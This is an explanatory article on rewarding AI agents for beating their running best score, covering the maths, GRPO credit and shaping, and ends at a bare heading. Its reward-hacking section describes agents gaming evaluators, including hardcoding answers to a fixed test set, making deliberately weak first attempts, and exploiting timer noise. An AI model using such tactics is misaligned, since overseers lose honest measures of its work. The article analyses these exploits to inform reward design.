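# Rewarding AI agents for beating their best result so far, and how such rewards can be gamed

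## What does it mean to reward an agent for beating its best result so far?

An AI agent that makes several attempts at one task can earn a reward each time it beats its best result so far, with a larger reward for a larger margin. An attempt that doesn't beat that result earns nothing. Researchers have used such rewards to train language models to revise computer programs and answers to math problems and, some years earlier, to train smaller neural networks to shorten delivery routes. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a numerical score of its performance.

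Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run, and an agent built on a large language model has to make it faster. The agent writes a new version and submits it to an evaluator, which uses a set of tests to check that the version still produces the right answers and a timer to measure how long it takes. The evaluator returns a score equal to the fraction of the original running time saved. A version that takes 60 seconds scores 0.40, and a version that fails a test or runs no faster than the original scores 0. The agent reads the score and any error messages, then writes another version. Each attempt and its feedback make up a turn, and the whole sequence of turns on the task is an episode.

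This is close to real practice. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite kernels over several turns. Kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup over a reference program. A correct kernel that only matches the reference program's speed therefore scores 1.3, and there is no maximum score. The scale used here is simpler and runs from 0 to 1.

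### Policy, reward and credit

An agent's policy is its way of choosing what to do next, given what it has seen. For a language model, the policy is the probabilities it gives each possible next piece of text, based on the task, the earlier versions and the feedback on them. Training changes the numbers inside the model so that the policy earns more reward.

The evaluator gives each attempt a score. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. The designer decides how to compute the reward from the scores, so the same scores can produce quite different rewards.

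Training usually aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from some turn onwards. Later rewards often count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours an agent that earns the reward sooner. Only the immediate reward counts when $\gamma$ is 0, and timing makes no difference when $\gamma$ is 1.

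A designer can reward an agent after every turn or only once, when the episode ends. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, treat this as the basic division among reward schemes for language models. A reward given only at the end, called a terminal reward, is easy to define but does not show which turns contributed to the result. An episode that ends with a fast program may contain one turn that found the right idea, two that changed nothing and one that broke the code. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines credit assignment as recognising which actions made a policy good or bad. With terminal rewards, this gets harder as episodes get longer. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) names this difficulty as the motive for a family of training methods.

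In the program example, the evaluator already returns a score after every turn, but this doesn't solve the problem. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) points out that a score measures how good the current version is, while credit should measure what the current turn contributed. An agent that resubmits its previous version unchanged gets the same score again without doing any work.

### The gain over the running best

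One way to turn scores into credit is to compare each new score with the record. Let $s_t$ be the score at turn $t$, and let $m_t$ be the running best, the highest score up to and including that turn. The gain over the running best is

$$g_t = \max(0,\ s_t - m_{t-1}).$$

If the new score beats the running best, the gain is the difference between the two, and the new score becomes the running best. Otherwise, the gain is zero and the running best stays the same.

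The formula needs a starting value, $m_0$. Liao and colleagues, who use this gain as one part of their training signal, set it to 0. *Learning Improvement Heuristics for Solving Routing Problems* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule but rewards decreases instead of increases, because shorter routes are better. Its agent starts from a complete route, and the length of that route is the first record. In the program example, a starting value of 0 also makes the original program's score the first record, since that program saves no time compared with itself.

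Suppose the agent takes five turns, producing versions that run in 60, 45, 50, 30 and 35 seconds. The table compares the gain with two similar measures. The adjacent difference is the new score minus the previous turn's score. The next column keeps the positive differences and replaces the negative ones with zero.

| Turn | Score | Running best after the turn | Adjacent difference | Adjacent difference, losses ignored | Gain over the running best |
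|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.80 | | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The simplest rule gives a terminal reward equal to the last score. That reward is 0.65, although the agent had a version that scored 0.70 one turn earlier.

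The scores add up to 2.80, but that total is hard to interpret as a measure of how good the program is. An agent that scored 0.56 on its first turn and then resubmitted the same program four times would also get 2.80.

The adjacent differences add up to 0.65, the same as the last score, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses this difference to reward agents that revise an answer after consulting another agent, but notes that an agent whose answer was already right, and stays right, earns nothing. To fix this, the paper averages the difference with the new score. The gain over the running best has the same drawback, since matching the record also earns nothing. Liao and colleagues add a separate reward for preserving a solution that already counts as a success.

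With losses ignored, the total rises to 0.75, which is more than any version scored. The extra 0.05 comes from the dip at turn 3, when the agent fell from 0.55 to 0.50 and was then rewarded again for the same climb on its way to 0.70. *Learning to Orchestrate Evolutionary Search* (2026) includes a similar reward term for a controller that steers a search through successive populations of candidate solutions. The term compares the best member of the current population with the best member of the previous one and ignores any decline. If each population keeps the previous one's best member, no decline can occur and the term equals the gain over the running best. If that member can be lost, the term can exceed that gain, as it does in the table.

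The gains over the running best add up to 0.70, the best score in the episode. Each gain is the amount by which the record rose on that turn, so the gains always add up to the difference between the starting value and the final record. Wu and colleagues state the equivalent result for routes, that without discounting the total reward is the improvement over the initial solution. With a discount factor below 1, the total is lower if any gains arrive after the first turn.

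The rule can also penalize an agent for falling short of its best result. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several turns, includes a reward of 0.1 times the difference between the new version's test pass rate and the best earlier one, which is negative when the new version does worse. For the scores in the table, the gains add up to 0.70 and the two turns that fell short each subtract 0.05, giving 0.60 before multiplying by 0.1.

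### From rewards to a changed policy

A reward of 0.70 is of little use to a training algorithm without something to compare it with, because 0.70 may be a poor result on an easy program and an excellent one on a hard program. Many current methods for language models run the same task several times and compare the rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Earlier methods trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward from the repeated runs.

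For agents the procedure works on whole episodes, as *SmartSnap* (2025) describes it. The current policy produces a group of episodes on one task, and each episode $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. Training then computes the episode's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes an episode's choices more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose four episodes on the slow program end with total gains of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The third episode halved the running time, but its choices become neither more nor less probable because its gain equals the group's mean.

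If all four episodes had ended at 0.70, every advantage would be zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the general problem that the learning signal vanishes when the samples in a group are too alike. With total gain as the only reward, a group of agents that all get stuck at the same record learns nothing from that task, even if a much faster program exists.

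GRPO in this form also does little for credit assignment, because it gives every step of an episode the same advantage, whatever that step contributed. *FIPO* (2026) tries to fix this limitation. In the five-turn episode, the fourth turn set the record and the fifth made the program slower, but both would receive the same advantage. This is a major reason to reward turns separately.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward at each step, in which a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards. Without the normalisation, the gains in the table would credit the five turns with 0.70, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 and 0. The last turn now gets nothing, as it should, but turn 3, which made the program slower, gets 0.15 because a record followed it. We can't tell from the scores alone whether turn 3 deserves this credit. The agent may have reorganised the code in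 a way that made the next improvement possible, and Wu and colleagues allow their agent to pass through worse routes for this reason. Or turn 3 may have been a mistake that the agent fixed at turn 4.

### The hope, and reward hacking

Such a reward is meant to make the agent keep trying while progress is possible and stop when it is not. An agent that has saved 55 seconds out of 100 can earn more only by saving more than 55. It earns nothing for resubmitting the same program, or for making the program worse and then restoring it.

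*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim for a model that writes code, reflects on it and corrects it. The paper seeks to reward improvements, penalise declines and discourage stalling while improvement is still possible, without punishing the model for standing still once its code passes every test. The model should also learn "when to stop". The formula compares each score with the previous one, not with the best so far. If the score hasn't changed, the model gets a bonus at the maximum score and a penalty below it.

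The plain gain over the running best has neither term. A sixth turn that fails to beat 0.70 leaves the total reward unchanged, so the formula gives the agent no reason to stop unless something else is added, such as a penalty for each turn. Some training set-ups don't let the agent choose when to stop. Liao and colleagues always run the full number of turns during training, even after the agent has succeeded, so that they can observe whether it preserves or damages a correct solution.

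Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that does not achieve what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about, from a proxy, the imperfect substitute that training optimises. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return, and shows that this condition is very demanding.

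The term does not imply intent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot could earn a high reward by hiding things in the wrong cupboards and under tables, and it would be doing exactly what its reward function specified.

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward rule itself is wrong, and the agent behaves badly by following it. For example, a rule that ignores losses between adjacent turns lets an agent earn reward by letting its score fall and then recover. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but the evaluator or environment has a flaw that the agent can exploit. If the evaluator always tests the program on the same ten inputs, the agent can submit a version that stores the ten answers and computes nothing. That version passes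 every test, runs almost instantly and sets a record close to 1, so the agent is rewarded for the full gain over its running best. The first kind of fault generally calls for a new reward rule, and the second for repairs to the evaluator or environment.

Measuring progress from the agent's best result so far stops it from earning extra reward by getting worse and then recovering. Depending on the details, the agent may still be able to earn reward by making its first attempts deliberately weak, by taking extra turns that don't improve the program, or by setting records that come more from timer noise than from better code.

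## Why measure progress from the best attempt and not from the last one?

Rewarding every improvement caused problems long before anyone trained language models to revise programs. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for driving towards the goal and received no penalty for driving away from it. It ended up riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

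### The cycling exploit

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cover a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. In an example from the slides, an agent on a short track loses 1 for every step and receives 100 on reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back leaves the agent 1 ahead. With no discounting and no limit on steps, an agent that shuttles back and forth will eventually collect more than the 100 at the goal.

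Writers on the subject often pair the bicycle with a soccer-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball, but it's less clear that the soccer example happened. *Reinforcement Learning* says an agent might learn to touch the ball over and over and neglect the game. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which credits the example to Ng, Harada and Russell, describes a robot that did learn to stand next to the ball and vibrate. There is better evidence for the bicycle example, because Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's own description of the circling.

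Dharna and colleagues quote a first-hand account from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' health and shields, but one of the game's races has shields that grow back. Instead of finishing off these units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. If the agents had been rewarded only for bringing an enemy's health and shields below their lowest level so far, they would have earned nothing for removing the regrown shields.

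Measuring from the best result so far doesn't stop every kind of circling. Dharna and colleagues also retell the story of a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for knocking over targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, scoring on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Its points total never fell, so each loop of the lagoon set a new record. Measuring from the best result helps only when the score can go down as well as up.

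If an agent is rewarded for each gain over its last attempt and losses are ignored, an agent that already has a version scoring 0.70 can submit one that scores 0.10, then resubmit the good version and collect 0.60. Doing this ten times earns 6.00, although no program can score more than 1.

### What goes wrong when losses are charged

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for losing progress. In Klassen's example, a step back now carries an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back earns 2 and then loses 4, for a net loss of 2, the same as before the designer added the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under certain conditions, bonuses built this way don't change the best policy.

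Taking reward away for lost progress causes a problem when the way to a better result leads through worse ones. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of learning algorithms that OpenAI built from three Sonic the Hedgehog video games. Moving right always earned reward and moving left always lost it, on a scale that made the end of each level worth 9,000. But some levels require the player to go left for a long time. In one part of Labyrinth Zone, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go back and then return to the furthest point already reached.

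Without discounting, the detour doesn't reduce the agent's total reward, because the agent regains on the way back what it lost on the way out. With discounting, it can, because the losses come first and count for far more than the later gains. The agents in these games act about 15 times a second, so the detour lasts roughly 300 to 450 steps. One of the algorithms that Nichol and colleagues tested used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 percent of its value and one 450 steps away about 1 percent. A simpler problem is that an agent that has never completed the detour has only ever seen the loss.

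The table applies three reward rules to the program example. In each case, the agent already has a version that scores 0.70. In the round trip, it submits a version that scores 0.10 and then resubmits the old one. In the detour, it reorganises the code, scores 0.10 for two turns and then reaches 0.90.

| Reward rule | Round trip, no discounting | Detour, no discounting | Detour, discount factor 0.8 |
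|---|---|---|---|
| Change since the last turn, losses ignored | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Change since the last turn, losses charged | 0 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Gain over the running best | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Ignoring losses rewards the pointless round trip, while subtracting them penalizes the useful detour if later rewards count for less. Rewarding only gains over the best score so far avoids both problems. It also treats an unfinished detour more sensibly. If the episode ends while the new code still scores 0.10, an agent whose losses are subtracted finishes with −0.60, even though it still has the 0.70 version to hand in. Measured from the best score so far, it finishes with 0.

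Nichol and colleagues made this change to the Sonic reward for training, so their agents earned reward only for increasing the maximum horizontal position reached in the current episode. Moving left carried no penalty, and covering the same ground again earned no reward. The benchmark's final scores still used the original reward. The paper reports a "sizable performance boost" from the change but gives no figure, so it's hard to tell how much of the agents' performance came from the new reward.

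The agents still scored far below people. Two standard learning algorithms, both trained with the changed reward on the test levels alone, averaged about 2,749 and 1,489 points, while human players averaged 7,438 after two hours of practice on other levels. Nichol and colleagues point out that the changed reward gives no information about when or how to go backwards. The agent no longer loses reward for a detour, but it still has to find the right one by chance.

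### Observed improvement and regret

Chen, Hoffman and colleagues at DeepMind had already used the same quantity to train a neural network to search, in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent* (2017). The network had to find the lowest point of a function without seeing its formula. It proposed a point, received the function's value there and proposed another, for up to 100 steps. The training functions were known and smooth, so the researchers could calculate directly how a small change to the network would change the result, which means this was not strictly reinforcement learning. They trained the network to minimise a loss, which works like a reward with its sign reversed.

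The choice of loss raised the same question as the Sonic reward. A loss based only on the last value gives the network very little information about the steps before it. A sum of all the values gives information at every step, but it also charges the network for each poor point it tries, including points that were worth trying. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a loss that they called observed improvement:

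$$L_{\text{OI}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left\{ f(x_t) - \min_{i<t} f(x_i),\ 0 \right\}$$

Here $f(x_t)$ is the value at the point tried on step $t$, and lower values are better. Each term is the gain over the best value so far, apart from the sign and the direction.

Networks trained on observed improvement found lower values than networks trained on the sum when tested on new functions of the kind used in training. They also did better on four standard test functions with two to six variables. In a one-variable example, the network trained on the sum tended to explore less and often missed the lowest point, while networks trained on observed improvement were still exploring in the later steps. The reward is meant to produce this continued exploration, but one example is weak evidence that it does. A related loss, based on a statistical estimate of the expected improvement at each point, performed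 about as well but was harder to train with.

Two years later, TV, Malhotra and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization*, argued that there was something better to train on. An optimiser's users care how far its best result falls short of the best possible one, a shortfall known as regret. So the paper trains the network on regret directly. With $s_t$ for the score at step $t$, $m_t$ for the running best and $s^*$ for the highest score possible, the two losses for one function are

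$$L_{\text{R}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{1}{\gamma^t} \max(0,\ s^* - m_t), \qquad L_{\text{OI}} = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{1}{\gamma^t} \max(0,\ s_t - m_{t-1}).$$

Higher scores are better here, and the minus sign turns improvement into a quantity to minimise. The formulas divide by the discount factor, so a value below 1 gives more weight to later steps, which is the opposite of its usual effect.

Suppose two ten-step searches both start at 0.40 and end at 0.70, when the best possible result is 0.80. One reaches 0.70 on the second step and the other only on the tenth. With a discount factor of 1, observed improvement scores them equally, because both improved by 0.30. Regret instead penalizes the network at every step for the gap between its best result so far and 0.80. From the second step on, the quick search is 0.10 short on nine steps, for a total of 0.90, while the slow one is 0.40 short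 on eight steps and 0.10 short on the last, for a total of 3.30.

TV and colleagues compared networks trained on regret with networks trained on observed improvement, changing only the loss and its discount factor. On functions of two variables, with 20 steps allowed, the network trained on regret did better early on and about the same by the end. On functions of six variables, with 60 steps, it did better throughout. Regret worked better with a discount factor of 0.98, which puts less weight on the early steps, when a random start makes large shortfalls unavoidable. Observed improvement worked better with a factor of 1. This fits the formula, since extra weight on later steps would make the same improvement worth more if the network delayed it.

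The paper presents the known optimum, $s^*$, as a target that guides the learning. Training on regret does require an estimate of it, though the trained network doesn't. But $s^*$ is a constant for any one function, and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change which way training pushes the network. As long as the scores stay below the estimated optimum, regret differs from observed improvement only in timing, because an early gain also reduces the loss on every later step. This difference fits the result for two variables, where the regret network reached about the same result sooner, but it doesn't explain the result for six. With a discount factor of 1 and a random starting point, minimising the observed-improvement loss means maximising the final record, so a network trained perfectly on it should not finish behind. The likelier reasons are that regret is easier to learn from, or that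 what the network learns from it carries over better to new functions.

### Shortening delivery routes

Wu and colleagues used the running best to reward an agent that changes a complete route by choosing two stops and reversing the order of everything between them. The reward is the gain over the running best, $f(\text{best}) - \min\{f(\text{best}),\ f(\text{new})\}$, where $f$ is the length of a route. Conventional search methods often accept a change only if it makes the route shorter, so they get stuck when no single change shortens it, even though two or three changes together might. Wu and colleagues accepted every move the agent chose, including those that made the route longer, and kept a record of the shortest route to return at the end. The reward suits this rule well because the agent can move away from its best route without a penalty.

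The task also has no terminal state, meaning that nothing the agent reaches counts as the end. A user should be able to stop the search at any time, so the agent should not learn to treat any particular step as the last. For routes with a single vehicle, training ran for only 200 changes at a time, because improvements come more often early on. When training cut the search off, the algorithm added an estimate of the rewards still to come instead of counting them as zero. The agents kept improving routes well after 200 changes. On problems with 100 stops, the average route length was 8.01 after 1,000 changes, 7.87 after 5,000 and 7.80 after 8,000, which is 40 times the training limit.

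For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran two widely used hand-written rules. First-improvement takes the first change it finds that shortens the route, and best-improvement takes the change that shortens it most. Both rules stop when no change shortens the route, so the researchers let them restart from a random solution. The table gives the average route length after 5,000 changes, with stops placed at random in a square with sides of length 1.

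| Problem | First-improvement | Best-improvement | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, 20 stops | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| One vehicle, 50 stops | 5.73 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| One vehicle, 100 stops | 8.00 | 7.94 | 7.87 |
| Limited-capacity vehicles, 20 customers | 6.15 | 6.13 | 6.12 |
| Limited-capacity vehicles, 50 customers | 10.87 | 10.67 | 10.45 |
| Limited-capacity vehicles, 100 customers | 16.85 | 16.55 | 16.03 |

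The agent's lead grows with the size of the problem. On the two largest problems, its results after 3,000 changes were already better than any the rules reached in 5,000. On small problems the difference is slight, and with 20 customers, best-improvement was very slightly ahead after 1,000 changes, at 6.15 against the agent's 6.16. The best specialised solvers still beat the agent on the largest problems, averaging 7.76 with one vehicle and 15.64 with limited-capacity vehicles. These results show that a trained agent can beat simple rules, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. Isolating it would take a second agent, trained in the same way but penalised when a change makes its solution worse.

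### Route search since then

Some learned route-finding methods don't need a running best. In *Learning for routing* (2025), Zhou, Lischka and colleagues divide the field into methods that construct a route from scratch and methods that improve an existing one. A construction method has no earlier attempt to beat, so its reward can be the negative of the finished route's length. *MixRoute* (2026) still uses that reward and describes its set-up as standard practice. Among the improvement methods, *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) groups Wu and colleagues' agent with later systems, up to 2024, that also make small changes to one complete route.

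In *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search and Adaptation*, Camerota Verdù, Castelli and Bortolussi (2024) still reward an agent only when it improves on the best route found so far. They show the agent both that route and the current one, which gives it the information to tell what would count as an improvement. Their contribution is a search method for agents that others have already trained. The search follows several routes at once. The agent makes a series of changes to each route, 20 in most of the experiments, before the search compares the routes and drops the worst. Comparing them after every change could discard a route that had to get longer before it could get shorter. With this search, the agents could handle problems ten times larger than those they had trained on.

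Hottung, Wong-Chung and Tierney (2025), in *Neural Deconstruction Search for Vehicle Routing Problems*, also set the minimum reward at zero, but they measure improvement from the current solution. Their network picks customers to remove from a set of routes, and a simple program puts them back one by one wherever they add least to the cost. The reward is the reduction in cost, or zero if the cost went up. They say this encourages "risk-taking policies". The network makes many attempts on the same solution, and training reinforces only the best of them. The method matched or beat the leading conventional solvers on three kinds of delivery problem.

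The bicycle went in circles because its reward ignored losses, but ignoring losses against the current solution is safe here because training scores each removal and rebuilding on its own. An attempt gets no credit for what happens in later rounds, so training doesn't reward the network for spoiling a solution now and repairing it later. The cycling exploit requires training that also credits a step with the reward for the recovery that follows, as happens when a language model's return adds up the rewards from several turns.

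## What does such a reward ask an agent to maximise?

Without discounting, an agent that earns the gain over its running best is working for a single number, the highest score it reaches before the episode ends. As the five-turn example showed, the gains add up to the total rise in the record. In symbols, $g_t = m_t - m_{t-1}$, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t = (m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) + \dots + (m_T - m_{T-1}) = m_T - m_0.$$

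All the records in between cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum.

In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. A designer can turn any function of an episode's scores into a reward for each turn by setting the reward equal to the change in that function, as long as the agent's state holds whatever is needed to compute the change. For the highest score, the state must hold the best score so far, and the reward is any increase in it. The same method works for the lowest score, or for the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return by its standard deviation.

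Training works on averages over many episodes, so the agent is maximising its expected final record, which favours agents whose attempts vary. Suppose one agent scores 0.60 on every attempt, while another scores 0.90 or 0.10 with equal probability. The second agent averages only 0.50 per attempt. But if each episode allows two attempts, it reaches 0.90 in three episodes out of four, so its final record averages 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the first.

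### Adding the gains to a terminal reward

Now suppose the designer already pays a terminal reward equal to the best score, and adds $\beta$ times the gain on every turn. The agent's total is

$$m_T + \beta\,(m_T - m_0) = (1+\beta)\,m_T - \beta\, m_0.$$

If $m_0$ is a constant, the bonus rescales and shifts the objective without changing the ranking of policies. If the agent's own first attempt sets $m_0$, the agent can influence it and this argument fails. The form of GRPO that gives each episode a single advantage subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels both the shift and the rescaling. With a constant $m_0$, the advantages are therefore unchanged, and the bonus has no effect on training.

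Any effect must therefore come through discounting or credit assignment. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that plain GRPO gives every turn the same credit, so a turn is credited even with rewards that arrived before it. Crediting each turn only with the gains from that turn onwards avoids this. Those gains add up to $m_T - m_{t-1}$, the final record minus the record before that turn.

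In the five-turn episode, a terminal reward credits every turn with 0.70. Subtracting the record each turn inherited gives the credits calculated earlier, which fall from 0.70 on the first turn to 0 on the last.

This changes the credit without changing the goal. The inherited record doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so subtracting it shifts the credit for every possible next attempt by the same amount. Over many episodes, this leaves the average direction of training unchanged and usually makes the updates less noisy. The paper describes the past rewards in plain GRPO as a bias that grows with each turn. That's a fair description of the credit one turn receives, but past rewards don't depend on the next attempt either, so they add noise to the updates without changing their average direction.

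The result is different if the terminal reward is for something other than the best score. For example, if the terminal reward equals the last score, an episode that reaches 0.66 and stays there earns a higher terminal reward than one that peaks at 0.70 and ends at 0.65. Adding rewards for gains over the best score so far, starting from 0, reverses the order, because the first episode then earns 1.32 in total (0.66 + 0.66) and the second earns 1.35 (0.70 + 0.65).

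Nägele and colleagues compared agents trained on their best result with agents trained on their last one. In a toy problem with ten steps, where agents had to pass through higher costs to reach the lowest, those trained on the best result learned much faster. To find out why, the researchers paused training and ran 1,000 episodes with a fixed policy. The updates for the best result were less noisy early in training and pointed in a somewhat different direction from those for the last result. On a harder task, simplifying diagrams of quantum computations, agents trained on the last result needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance.

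In a search for programs that protect quantum computers from errors, the two kinds of agent did about equally well on five tasks. On five related tasks, the agents trained on the best result did between 3 and 62 percent better, averaged over all of training. Nägele and colleagues also saw slow early learning when episodes lasted many hundreds of steps. They suggest this happens because an untrained agent mostly makes its solution worse, so it falls behind its starting point and earns zero reward for almost the entire episode.

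### What discounting adds

At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 0.30 is worth 0.30 on turn 1 but only $0.30 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.197$ on turn 5. The sum no longer telescopes completely. Collecting the terms for each record gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} g_t = \gamma^{T-1} m_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1} m_t - m_0.$$

The weights on the records $m_1$ to $m_T$ add up to 1, so the agent is now maximising a weighted average of its running best over the episode. With five turns and a discount factor of 0.9, the final record has a weight of about 0.66, and the four earlier records have a combined weight of about 0.34.

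Discounting can change which agent ranks higher. The five-turn episode ended with a record of 0.70, but its discounted gains add up to about 0.644. An agent that scored 0.65 on its first turn and never improved would earn 0.65, so the discounted reward ranks it higher even though its user ends up with a slower program.

Wu and colleagues' stated goal was for their agent to improve the first route as much as possible within the step limit. But they set the discount factor below 1, so the reward they trained on also favoured making those improvements early.

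### Is it shaping?

People who add rewards of this kind often call them shaping, meaning extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal that some other reward defines. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when such guidance is safe. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, known as the potential, and add to each step's reward the bonus

$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x),$$

where $x$ is the state before the step and $x'$ the state after it. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Klassen sets out the proof. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(x)$, so the best action stays the best. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, no other kind of bonus carries this guarantee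 unless the designer assumes something about the task.

The theorem has a condition that is easy to miss. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the bonuses over an episode of $N$ steps and found that they change the return by

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(x_N) - \Phi(x_0).$$

The potential of the starting state, $\Phi(x_0)$, is harmless because the agent's actions cannot change it. The potential of the final state does depend on the agent's actions, so it has to be zero however the episode ends, including when it runs out of turns.

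Grześ gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the designer assigns the worthless ending a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the agent receives $1{,}000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second. The agent should then choose the worthless ending for any discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

If the potential is the agent's running best, $m_t$, and there is no discounting, the bonus on each turn is $m_t - m_{t-1}$, which is the gain. The theorem may or may not apply, depending on what happens on the last turn.

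If the potential drops to zero at the end, the agent loses reward equal to its record. In the five-turn episode, it would receive 0.40, 0.15, 0 and 0.15 on the first four turns and then lose 0.70 on the fifth, for a total of zero. Every episode that starts from the same record has the same total, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. If the potential doesn't drop to zero, the agent keeps a total bonus of $m_T - m_0$, so its objective also includes the final record.

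A bonus that cancels can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different guesses about how good its options are. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best potential possible, the true value of every square. The agent learned quickly when its initial guesses were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

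With discounting, the shaping bonus becomes $\gamma m_t - m_{t-1}$, which is smaller than the gain by $(1-\gamma)m_t$. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with a record of 0.70 receives a bonus of −0.07 on a turn that changes nothing, and −0.025 on a turn that raises the record to 0.75. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous, positive potential gives a negative bonus when the improvement is small enough. The bonus still preserves the best policy, but it no longer immediately rewards every new record.

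The theorem's term "shaping" therefore applies only when another reward defines the task and the agent's accumulated gains are subtracted at the end. Wu and colleagues' agent has no other reward, so its objective is the gain over the running best, and subtracting the gains would leave it with nothing to learn from. If an agent does have another reward, and that reward is already the best score, keeping the gains is also harmless when there is no discounting, because they only rescale that reward.

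### Why the agent needs to know its record

The right choice can depend on what the agent has already achieved. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows this with a two-step problem in which only the highest score counts. The first step always gives a score of 6. For the second, the agent chooses between a gamble that gives 12 or 0 with equal probability and a safer option that gives 9 or 7.

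An agent that remembers its score of 6 should gamble. If it loses, it still has the 6, so its final record will average 9, compared with 8 for the safer option. An agent that starts at the second step faces the same options but has no earlier score to fall back on. It should play safe, because the gamble averages only 6 and the safer option still averages 8. The two options are equally good with a record of exactly 4, and the gamble is better with any higher record.

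The agent therefore needs information about its running best as well as its current situation. A language model has this information if it is given all of its earlier scores. Wu and colleagues' policy is given only the current route, although its reward depends on the shortest one found so far. This matters less than it would in the gambling problem, because reversing part of a route always has the same result. Without discounting, the best plan is whatever leads to the shortest route, regardless of the running best. With discounting, the running best matters again, because a quick, modest improvement to the current route is worth making only if it beats the shortest route so far.

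### The max-reward Bellman equation

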